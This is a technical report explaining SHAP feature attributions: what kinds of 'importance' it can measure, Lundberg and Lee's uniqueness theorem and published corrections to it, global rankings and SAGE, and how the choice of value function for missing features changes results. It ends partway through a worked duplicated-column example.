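# SHAP feature importance and its relation to concept-level explanations

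## Features, concepts and what "importance" can mean

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine-learning model's prediction by dividing it among the model's inputs, giving each input a number. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington introduced it in 2017, building on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Concept-level explanations instead assign importance to ideas that a person would name, such as stripes in a photograph or work experience in a loan application, whether or not any single input corresponds to the idea. Both kinds of result tend to be called "importance", but the word has several meanings, and even in ordinary data a feature or concept can be important in one sense and not in another.

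### Models, features and concepts

A model here is a function that takes in numbers and returns a number. A bank, for example, might have a table of past loans with one row per borrower. The columns hold income, existing debt, years in the current job, number of previous employers, age and postcode, and the last column records whether the borrower repaid. The bank trains a model on this table to estimate the chance that a new applicant will repay. Each column the model takes as input is a feature.

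Suppose the model returns a prediction score of 0.68 for one applicant. The bank lends only at 0.70 or above, so it refuses. The refusal is a decision, which depends on a threshold that the bank chose separately. SHAP is usually used to divide up the score among the features. A feature that lowered this applicant's score by 0.03 changed the decision, but the same reduction from a score of 0.95 would not have.

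In a model that labels photographs, each pixel is a feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. The numbers a layer produces for a given photograph are its activations. The final layer produces a score for each label, such as 0.93 for "zebra".

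A concept is a property that people can name or recognise and that may extend over many features. Stripes in a photograph are one example. A stripe is a pattern across many pixels and can appear anywhere in the frame, and a dark pixel may belong to a stripe in one picture and a tyre in another. Concepts also occur in tabular data. A bank's table might have no column for work experience, even though years in the job, previous employers and age together carry much of that information. A network may also represent a concept internally, and researchers then search for it in the activations, often as a direction called a concept vector.

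In this report, "feature" always means an input to the model, and "internal feature" means a unit inside it, such as a pattern of activations that responds to fur. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use "feature" for both.

### One prediction or the whole model

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, observe that people have historically considered a model interpretable when they could summarise its behaviour as a whole. A linear model can be summarised this way because it has one coefficient per feature, and the coefficients are the same for every input. An ensemble of 2,000 decision trees can't be, but a single prediction of the ensemble is much easier to describe. A local explanation describes one such prediction, while a global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many inputs. In the notation of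 *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a local feature attribution is a vector $\phi \in \mathbb{R}^d$ with one number for each of the model's $d$ features.

The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* uses the example of a model that estimates a passenger's chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. Age adds about 0.25 to the estimated probability for Johnny, aged 8, but subtracts about 0.06 for Henry, aged 47. Both travelled first class, which adds 0.02 for Johnny and 0.16 for Henry. A single global figure for age would hide the fact that age raises the estimate for one passenger and lowers it for the other.

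Local explanations can still show how a model behaves overall when they are combined. In 2016, Lundberg and Lee lined up explanations of many individual predictions from a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They found that marital status was the most powerful predictor, which led them to suspect that many people had reported a couple's joint income instead of their own.

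### Three questions under one word

Someone at the bank who asks whether income is important may be asking one of three questions. The first is whether the model uses income, so that changing only that entry would change the score. The second is whether income helps to predict repayment, so that a lender without the column would predict worse. The third is whether income causes repayment, so that a pay rise would make a borrower more likely to repay. This third question is about the world and doesn't involve a model. The same distinctions apply to images. If most zebra photographs show savannah grass, grass helps to predict the label and a model may well use it, but the grass doesn't cause the animal to be a zebra.

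*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes these questions precise by defining what it means for a feature to have no importance, an idea borrowed from the null hypothesis in statistics. Here $X_j$ is the feature, $X_{-j}$ is all the other features, $Y$ is the outcome and $f$ is the model.

- The feature is functionally null if $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every input $x$ and some function $g$, which means that the model does not depend on it anywhere. This is the question of use.
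- For prediction there are several nulls. The feature is marginally null if $X_j$ and $Y$ are statistically independent, and conditionally null if they are independent once the other features are known. It is risk-null if the best achievable average error, within some chosen class of models, is the same with and without it.
- The feature is causally null if $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x_j))$ is the same for every value $x_j$, where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of merely observing it.

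The prediction question needs more than one definition because a feature can be useless alone but informative when combined with another. Suppose two columns each record a fair coin flip, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Neither column alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. A feature's usefulness also depends on the class of models. Raskutti and colleagues give the case $Y = X_1^2$ with a second column $X_2 = X_1^2$. The second column adds no information once $X_1$ is known, so it is conditionally null. But a lender restricted to linear models needs it, because no linear function of $X_1$ reproduces $X_1^2$.

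A duplicated feature separates the question of use from the question of prediction. Suppose the bank records income twice, once from the application form and once from the tax office, and the two entries always agree. Suppose also that the model averages them:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2.$$

The model uses both columns, since $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(2,0) = 1$. Yet the bank could delete either one and predict exactly as well, so each is conditionally null given the other. Changing the figure in the tax-office column also has no causal effect on how much money a person has.

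A model that uses only the tax-office column, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, gives every real applicant the same score as the averaging model. Only the averaging model uses the application-form column, but scoring real applicants, however many, can't show which model the bank is running. Telling them apart requires an input such as $(2,0)$, where the two incomes disagree, and no real applicant has such incomes. Any method for determining which features a model uses must therefore either inspect the model's formula or feed it inputs unlike the data.

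In other common arrangements, the answers differ in other ways. The table describes four of the structures that Raskutti and colleagues study, using the bank example.

| Column | Does the model use it? | Informative alone? | Adds information to the rest? | Causes repayment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of income; the model averages both | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Postcode, which tracks income; the model ignores it | No | Yes | No | No |
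| Schooling, which affects repayment only through income; the model uses income alone | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of savings accounts, which reflects an unrecorded habit of caution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Raskutti and colleagues then ran common importance methods on simulated data with structures like these. Each dataset had 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. With near-duplicate pairs, permutation importance (shuffle one column and record how much worse the predictions get) gave the copies high importance. Leave-one-covariate-out, which refits the model without the feature, gave both features in each pair little importance, because the remaining one supplied nearly the same information. Its scores for the real features were so low that estimation error in the noise features obscured them.

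On chains like the one from schooling to income to repayment, SAGE gave the early links more importance than the other methods did. SAGE is related to SHAP, but it divides up a model's predictive performance instead of a single prediction. It averages over many groups of features, and schooling improves prediction in the groups that lack income. Giving schooling credit for this is a mistake by the conditional standard, but it is closer to right for somebody interested in causes.

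The same split appears in real data. The researchers also trained a model to tell two types of tumour apart using 300 molecular measurements from 461 samples. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline input, ranked the protein beta-catenin high, but a test for conditional dependence found no dependence for beta-catenin once the other measurements were known. The reverse was true for one microRNA. Nobody knows the right answer for these tumours, so the disagreement doesn't show that either method is wrong, but a biologist choosing what to study next would get a different list from each.

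For the bank, the choice of question can matter legally and morally. If the bank deletes the column for sex, the model no longer depends on sex in the functional sense, but average scores may still differ between men and women because other columns carry information about sex. Deleting the column therefore does not guarantee demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires scores to be independent of the protected attribute. In Raskutti and colleagues' scheme, that requirement is marginal nullity.

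SHAP takes the trained model as given and divides its output among the input features, so it mainly describes how the model uses those features. But the calculation needs a rule for replacing missing features, and some rules make the SHAP values depend on correlations in the data as well.

### Importance and influence

Even when the question is only how a model uses a feature, "importance" can refer to two different quantities. In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, Främling (2023) uses "importance" for how much the output can change when the feature changes, and "influence" for how far the feature's current value has moved the output from a reference level. SHAP values are influences in this sense. His example is a student's average grade, where the importance of each course is the number of credits it carries. Calculating a course's influence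 also requires a reference level, such as the average grade of the year group, and the influence is how far the course has pulled the student's average above or below that level.

For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, the weight times the distance from the average. Främling took

$$f(x) = 0.4x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.1x_4$$

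with every feature between 0 and 1, and explained the input where all four equal 0.5, which is exactly average. Every influence there is zero. The Shapley estimates averaged between −0.001 and 0.004 over 50 runs, and their signs changed at random from one run to the next. His own measure, contextual importance, is the range of outputs reachable by varying one feature, as a share of the full range of the output. It returned 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

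Främling concludes that influence gives hardly any information in such a case. That seems too harsh, because a row of zeros is the correct answer for an applicant who asks why her score differs from the average when it does not. It is the wrong answer if she has just been refused and wants to know which entry could raise her score most, and Främling is right that people will ask a credit model that question. Even then, her age may have the largest contextual importance, and she cannot change it.

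Främling's measure can also produce applicants who could not exist, because it varies one column while holding the rest fixed. If the income column is duplicated, for example, an applicant can end up with two different incomes. Främling acknowledges the problem and notes that it also affects Shapley methods that work on any model.

Averaging the magnitudes of many SHAP values is a common way to turn influences into a measure of global importance. In the linear example, it recovered the four weights, but with more scatter. On the Titanic data, it gave gender 0.48 of the total importance, while permutation importance and contextual importance each gave it 0.24. Främling calls the Shapley figure surprisingly high, but there is no true value to check it against, and he has been developing contextual importance since the 1990s.

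### From Shapley to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then split their earnings. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". When the value is applied to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Forming the coalition at random means averaging over the orders in which features can be added, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one arbitrarily. In the textbook's Titanic example, the contributions of fare and ticket class to Johnny's prediction even changed sign with the order in which the analyst added the features.

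Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied the Shapley value to linear regression in 2001 to deal with correlated predictors, which make regression coefficients hard to interpret. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes this method as training a separate model on every subset of the features. With 20 features, that is over a million models.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, shifted from explaining the whole model to explaining individual predictions, and used sampling to avoid computation that grows exponentially with the number of features. The version that Lundberg and Lee adopted also does not require retraining. It approximates the removal of a feature by averaging the model's output over values drawn from the training data. Other researchers independently developed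 nearly the same sampling scheme as part of a broader framework, Quantitative Input Influence.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), does not use game theory. It explains a prediction by fitting a small, simple model to the complex one near a single input. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches and hides various combinations of them, replacing each hidden patch with an average of its surroundings. It records the complex model's score for each altered image, then fits a linear model to those scores in which each patch is either present or absent. The coefficients are the attributions. LIME made it normal to explain a prediction in units larger than the raw inputs, though a patch of pixels is not yet a concept like "striped".

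Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and the Shapley methods produce explanations of the same form, a sum with one term per feature, but weight the combinations of present and absent features differently. Ribeiro and his co-authors had chosen LIME's weights by rule of thumb. In a 2016 test on a decision tree with ten features, Lundberg and Lee found that these weights could reverse the direction of a feature's estimated effect compared with the Shapley weights. In their 2017 paper, they set out conditions that an additive explanation should meet and argued that only the Shapley value meets them all.

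## Lundberg and Lee's definition of feature importance

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee propose explaining each prediction of a tree ensemble or deep network with a second, far simpler model, which they call the explanation model. SHAP values are the coefficients of this explanation model.

### Features as switches

The explanation model's inputs indicate which features are present, rather than their values. Suppose the bank's model uses only income, debt and years in the job. For any one applicant, the explanation model then has three inputs, each equal to 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is missing. Lundberg and Lee call these simplified inputs. They write $x'$ for the applicant's actual pattern, here $(1,1,1)$ because all three features are present, and $z'$ for patterns in general, such as $(1,0,1)$, where debt is missing.

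A function $h_x$ maps each pattern to an input the bank's model can score. $h_x(1,1,1)$ is the applicant's own row, and $h_x(1,0,1)$ is her row with another value in place of her debt. The function has to be specific to her because the pattern $(1,1,1)$ doesn't include her income.

Let $f$ be the bank's model and $g$ the explanation model. A local method tries to keep $g(z')$ close to $f(h_x(z'))$ for patterns near $x'$. Lundberg and Lee consider only explanation models that are sums:

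$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i.$$

Here $M$ is the number of switches, $\phi_0$ is the base value when every switch is off, and $\phi_i$ is the amount that switch $i$ adds. Ten switches have 1,024 patterns, which $g$ describes with eleven numbers. Unless the original model is also a sum, $g$ must differ from it on some patterns.

Lundberg and Lee show that six earlier methods produce explanations of this form, though the methods differ in what they do when a switch is off. One of the six, DeepLIFT, compares a neural network's output with its output for a reference input, then works back through the layers to divide the difference among the features. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, does the same with every reference activation set to zero.

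| Method | What replaces a missing feature |
|---|---|
| LIME | For a word, a count of zero; for a patch of an image, the average of neighbouring pixels |
| DeepLIFT | A reference value that the user chooses |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Zero |
| Shapley regression values | Nothing: a model trained without the feature makes the prediction |
| Shapley sampling values | Values drawn from the training data, with the outputs averaged |
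| Quantitative Input Influence | Nearly the same sampling scheme |

Nothing in the definition ties a switch to a single feature, as LIME's patches of pixels show.

### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Any list of $M+1$ numbers fits the additive form, so Lundberg and Lee add three properties to narrow the choice.

Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the prediction exactly:

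$$f(x) = g(x') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i.$$

Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to have an attribution of zero: if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$. In a bank table with no blank cells, every entry of $x'$ is 1, so the condition has no effect.

Consistency compares two models, $f$ and $f'$, on the same input. Write $f_x(z')$ for $f(h_x(z'))$, and $z' \setminus i$ for the pattern $z'$ with switch $i$ turned off. The amount that switch $i$ adds to a pattern under model $f$ is then

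$$\Delta_i(f, z') = f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i).$$

Consistency requires that $\phi_i(f', x) \geq \phi_i(f, x)$ if $\Delta_i(f', z') \geq \Delta_i(f, z')$ for every pattern $z'$. For example, suppose the bank replaces its model, and income adds at least as much to this applicant's score under the new model as under the old, whichever other features are present. Then her attribution for income must not fall.

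Splitting a model's score equally among its features violates consistency. Suppose income adds 0.20 to a score and debt subtracts 0.10, so an equal split of the 0.10 total gives each feature 0.05. If the bank changes its model so that debt subtracts 0.30 while income still adds 0.20, the total becomes −0.10 and each feature gets −0.05. Income's attribution changes from positive to negative even though its contribution stays the same.

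### The formula

According to Lundberg and Lee's first theorem, only one additive explanation has all three properties, and its attributions are the Shapley values. With $F$ for the set of all features and $f_x(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr].$$

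The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to a group $S$ that lacks it. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$, $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $|F|!$ orders in total. The sum is therefore the average contribution of $i$ over all orders of the features.

Lundberg and Lee give this version when they describe Shapley regression values. The version in their theorem contains a slip. It sums over all patterns $z' \subseteq x'$, and the bracket is $f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i)$, so only patterns that contain $i$ contribute to the sum. However, the weights are still the ones for groups without $i$. When every switch is on, the printed weight includes the factorial of −1, which is undefined.

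*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, checked a case with one of the three switches off, which avoids the undefined term. The printed formula gave the two remaining features ½ each, a total of 1, although the prediction was 2 above the base value. The right weight for a group $S$ that contains $i$ is $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!/n!$, where $n$ is the number of features present. The error does not affect the idea, but code that follows the printed theorem would return wrong numbers.

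### Two worked examples

Lundberg and Lee illustrate the formula with two small problems, which they also gave to volunteers in a user study. The first is to divide a patient's sickness score of 2 between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 2 when the patient has both symptoms, 5 when she has only one and 0 when she has neither.

With two features, both weights are ½. Treat a missing symptom as one that the patient does not have. Fever adds 5 when it comes first and changes the score from 5 to 2 when it comes second:

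$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(5-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-5) = 1.$$

Cough gets 1 by the same calculation, and the two add up to the score of 2.

Each symptom's value of 1 is the average of +5, its contribution when it is added first, and −3, its contribution when it is added second. This value could easily mislead a doctor who read it as the effect of removing the symptom. Curing this patient's cough would raise her score from 2 to 5, although the cough has a positive attribution. The explanation model is also wrong about patients with one symptom. It gives $g(1,0) = 1$, but the real score is 5.

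In the second problem, three men answer questions and earn a joint profit equal to the best score any of them achieves. They score 5, 4 and 0, so the profit is $5. With three players, the weights are ⅓ for joining nobody, ⅙ for joining either of the others alone, and ⅓ for joining both:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(5-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(5-4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(5-0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(5-4) = 3,$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(4-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(5-5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(4-0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(5-5) = 2.$$

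The third man never raises the maximum, so he gets nothing. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, so they share it equally. Only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar, so he keeps it.

### Why the answer is unique

Other ways of dividing the $5 may look just as reasonable, and each breaks a different condition.

| Rule | First man | Second man | Third man | Total | What it breaks |
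|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Nothing |
| Equal shares | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 | Consistency |
| What the group would lose without him | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Local accuracy |
| What he adds in a fixed order (third, second, first) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | Symmetry |

Symmetry, the condition in the last row, requires two players who make the same contribution to every group to receive the same amount. Lundberg and Lee do not list it, but it is part of the result on which their theorem rests. In 1985, the game theorist H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to what the whole group earns. It corresponds to local accuracy, and strong monotonicity corresponds to consistency. Shapley's own 1953 proof used efficiency, symmetry, linearity and a rule that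 a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Young's version suits explanations well because a user can understand consistency as a statement about two models.

Lundberg and Lee claim that symmetry is redundant in their setting because consistency implies it. Van Batenburg disproves this with a counterexample. Two features are worth 1 each on their own, 3 together and 0 when both are missing. A rule removes them in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop, so the first gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the second gets 1 − 0 = 1. These attributions sum to the correct total. The rule is also consistent, because each attribution is one particular contribution of that feature and cannot fall if all of the feature's contributions rise or stay the same. But the rule violates symmetry, because the two features are interchangeable and receive different amounts. Van Batenburg traces the error to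 a step in the supplementary proof that swaps the two features, which already assumes symmetry.

Without symmetry, a whole family of methods satisfies the remaining conditions, including local accuracy and consistency. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes these methods as random order values, which average over the orders of arrival and may weight some orders more than others. The Shapley value is the member of the family that weights all orders equally. Lundberg and Lee's statement that every non-Shapley method violates local accuracy or consistency is therefore false as stated.

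Adding a symmetry requirement fixes the problem, and most users would accept it, since few people want identical features to receive different credit. Van Batenburg proves uniqueness with symmetry restricted to features that are present in the input. Without this restriction, symmetry could conflict with missingness by requiring a present feature to receive the same credit as an absent one. However, someone with a reason to put certain features first might reject symmetry, and then the theorem is no reason for that person to use SHAP.

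Given symmetry, a small example shows why only one set of attributions is possible. Consistency works in both directions, so if a feature contributes the same amounts in two models, its attributions must be equal. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes Young's own observation that this weaker condition is enough. In *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, Pintér (2008) uses it to connect an asymmetric game to one in which all the players are alike. Here are the three games in his example.

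| Group | Game v | Game w | Game z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any player alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The conditions alone determine player 2's share in game v. In game z, the players are interchangeable and earn 3 together, so each must get 1. In both z and w, player 3 adds nothing alone, 2 when joining either of the other players, and 1 when joining both, so player 3 must also get 1 in w. That leaves 3 of the 4 earned in w for players 1 and 2, who are interchangeable there, so each gets 1.5. Player 2 contributes the same amounts in v as in w, and so must get 1.5 in v. The Shapley formula also gives 1.5.

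Pintér proves that such a chain exists for every game and every player, so the conditions always allow only one solution. The argument applies to explanations only if every game in the chain corresponds to some model. Van Batenburg ensures this by assuming that $h_x$ never maps two different patterns to the same input.

### What the theorem leaves open

The steps so far assume that we know $f_x(S)$, the output when only some features are present. An ordinary model cannot score an input with missing features, so the analyst has to decide what a missing feature means before computing Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem does not determine this choice, because they state it only "for a given simplified input mapping".

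The sickness score shows how much depends on that choice. In the calculation above, a missing symptom was one that the patient did not have, and each symptom received +1. Suppose instead that a missing symptom is one that nobody has asked about, and that half of all patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently of each other. With both answers missing, the expected score is $(2+5+5+0)/4 = 3$. Knowing only that the patient has a fever, it is $(2+5)/2 = 3.5$. Then

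$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(3.5 - 3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 3.5) = -0.5,$$

and cough gets −0.5 too. The patient, the model and the score are the same, but both attributions have changed sign. Each pair is the unique Shapley answer to its own question. The first question is why this patient scores more than a healthy person, and the second is why she scores less than a typical patient.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say this rule, the value function, is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. They list three common versions: a single reference input, an average over background data, and an average over only the cases that match the features present. Lundberg and Lee chose the last for their definition of SHAP. They write it as $f_x(z') = E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, the model's expected output given the features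 in $S$, and approximate it with simpler averages.

So the uniqueness theorem is a weaker argument for SHAP than it may seem. It is a good reason to use Shapley weights once the value function has been chosen, but it doesn't support choosing one value function over another.

### What a SHAP value measures

In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee write that SHAP gives each feature "an importance value for a particular prediction". The paper's definition is narrower in several ways than one gloss on SHAP importance, "the degree to which a model's decisions can be attributed to a feature", which does not appear in the paper.

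Return to the applicant with a score of 0.68. Suppose the bank's average score is 0.80, and her SHAP values are +0.05 for income, −0.14 for debt and −0.03 for years in the job:

$$0.80 + 0.05 - 0.14 - 0.03 = 0.68.$$

SHAP values have a sign and are in the same units as the model's output. Debt lowered her estimated chance of repaying by 14 percentage points relative to the average. For a model that predicts house prices in dollars, the SHAP values would be in dollars. The word "degree" is misleading because it suggests a share between 0 and 100%. Her score is 0.12 below average and debt's SHAP value is −0.14, which would be 117% of the difference.

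The gloss also refers to decisions, but a SHAP value describes only the score, not the bank's refusal.

A SHAP explanation depends on the base value, which is the average score the applicant is compared with. If the bank took its background data from wealthier customers with an average score of 0.90, this applicant's attributions would add up to −0.22 instead of −0.12, even though the model and her score had not changed. A list of SHAP values is therefore incomplete without the base value.

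Lundberg and Lee made a small mistake in the base value for linear models. For $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ with independent features, they correctly give the attributions as $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$ but give the base value as $b$. It should be the average prediction, $b + \sum_j w_j E[x_j]$. With $b$ as the base value, local accuracy fails unless $\sum_j w_j E[x_j] = 0$.

A SHAP value is the amount by which a feature moves one prediction away from the average prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. It is measured in the units of the model's output.

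### From single predictions to a global ranking

Most people who meet SHAP in a published analysis see a bar chart that ranks features for the whole model. The height of each bar is usually the mean absolute SHAP value. In Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-Table*, the formula for feature $j$ over a sample of $m$ inputs is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\varphi_{ij}|,$$

where $\varphi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for input $i$. The absolute value is necessary because the positive and negative values tend to cancel. In the linear model, for example, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$ averages to exactly zero however large the weight is. For the two Titanic passengers, whose ages contributed about +0.25 and −0.06, the mean absolute value is 0.155.

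Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Kim and colleagues prove that the ranking cannot stand in for it, using the model

$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\,\{X_1^2 - E(X_1^2)\} + c\,X_2,$$

where the two features are independent with mean zero and $X_1$ is symmetric around zero. If $a$ is large enough, $X_1$ ranks first. But the output rises as $X_1$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the best straight-line summary gives $X_1$ a slope of zero and $X_2$ a slope of $c$. A reader who saw $X_1$ at the top of the chart and concluded that more of it means a higher score would be wrong for half of the inputs. Kim and colleagues suggest printing a regression coefficient next to each SHAP importance, with a measure of how well the regression reproduces the model.

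The mean can also be small for a feature that strongly affects a few people's scores. Suppose one applicant in a thousand has a past bankruptcy, which cuts their score by 0.50, while the choice of branch moves every applicant's score by 0.01. The mean absolute SHAP value for bankruptcy is about 0.001, a tenth of the value for branch. These means fairly describe how much each feature moves scores on average, but they are a poor guide to which features a regulator should examine.

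The uniqueness theorem applies to the attributions for each prediction, not to the feature ranking. Combining those attributions into a bar chart is a separate convention. Unlike the SHAP values for one prediction, the bars do not add up to a meaningful quantity.

In 2020 Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, called the mean absolute value a heuristic and proposed SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula directly to a global quantity. In SAGE, the worth of a group of features is the amount by which it reduces the model's average error:

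$$v_f(S) = E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is a measure of error, $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction, and $f_S$ is the model's expected output when it has only the features in $S$. The SAGE values add up to the model's total predictive power. They also equal the average of SHAP values calculated for each prediction's error instead of the prediction itself. The signs in this average are useful because a negative value means the feature makes the model's predictions worse.

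A feature can affect a model's predictions without being related to the true outcome. Suppose two columns each hold +1 or −1 at random and the true outcome equals the first column, but a badly trained model has learned from noise and predicts the sum of both. For every input, each column's SHAP value is +1 or −1, so the two columns tie in the SHAP ranking, each with a mean absolute value of 1.

Now measure the squared error. It averages 1 with neither column, 0 with the first alone, 2 with the second alone and 1 with both. The SAGE values are

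$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-1) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-1) = -1.$$

The two columns move the predictions equally, but the first improves them and the second makes them worse by the same amount. The mean absolute SHAP value cannot show this difference because its calculation never uses the true outcomes.

Covert and colleagues used this property to find damaged data. They took a model trained on a Portuguese bank's marketing records and shifted the month column by one in the test data. The model's error rose from 0.204 to 0.300, and the SAGE value for month dropped sharply, which pointed to the faulty column.

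They also tested whether the importance of a group of features predicts how well a new model performs with only that group. They retrained models on several thousand groups from each of five datasets and correlated performance with the group's total importance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, by at most 0.002, and the second highest on the other two. On the bank data, its correlation was 0.9937, against 0.9918 for permutation importance. The comparison did not include the mean absolute SHAP value, which the usual bar chart plots, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse that measure would have done.

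SAGE, as Covert and colleagues define it, can assign importance to a column that the model ignores if that column carries information about the columns the model does use. The bank's postcode column could therefore get a high score even if the model never uses it. In practice, their algorithm fills in missing features without regard to the features that are present, so the results reflect more of what the model uses and less of the information each column contains.

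## How a feature is left out, and how SHAP values are computed

Most trained models need a complete input. If an applicant's debt is missing, a linear model has nothing to multiply by the weight for debt, and a neural network lacks one of the inputs to its first layer. A model that can handle an occasional blank may still fail on a row with nine of its ten entries missing. The bank could train a separate model for each subset of features, but it would then be explaining models other than the one that scored the applicant. Most analysts keep the one model and fill each gap with a substitute value.

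### Three substitutes for a missing feature

Write $S$ for the features that are present, $\bar{S}$ for those that are missing, $x$ for the input and $X$ for a random row of the data. Three value functions are common:

- The conditional expectation, $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S]$, fills the gaps from rows that match the input on the features in $S$.
- The marginal expectation, $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, fills them from all rows, whether or not they match.
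- A fixed baseline, $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, fills them from one reference input $x'$.

Suppose the applicant earns $200,000 and her debt is missing. The conditional expectation uses the debts of people who earn about as much as she does. The marginal expectation uses the debts of all customers, so some completed rows combine her salary with a student's overdraft. A baseline uses a single figure, such as zero or the average debt.

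Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation and derive the marginal and baseline versions by simplifying it. If the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the conditional and marginal expectations are equal. If the model is also linear, its average output equals its output for an average row, so that row can serve as a baseline.

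The simplification matters because popular software relies on it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, compared the value function in each method's definition with the one its algorithm estimates. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in Lundberg and Lee's paper, is defined using a conditional expectation but estimates a marginal one. When features are correlated, the software therefore estimates a different quantity from the one in the definition. Kumar and colleagues, like many others, call the marginal version "interventional", which adds to the confusion.

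Even the marginal version has two forms, because an algorithm can draw the missing values together from one row or draw each column separately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example with two columns that are both 0 in half the rows and both 1 in the other half. The model multiplies them. Its average output is 0.5 if both values come from the same row, but 0.25 if they are drawn separately. The output for the input $(1,1)$ is 1, so the SHAP values of the two features add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

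### A duplicated column

Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Both features have a mean of 0 in the data, and both equal 1 in the input to be explained. The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, and 1 when $x_1$ is known, with or without $x_2$. The methods differ only in $v(\{2\})$, the expected output when only $x_2$ is known.

Under the conditional expectation, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$ and

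$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The marginal expectation ignores the link between the columns, so $v(\{2\}) = E[X_1] = 0$ and

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.$$

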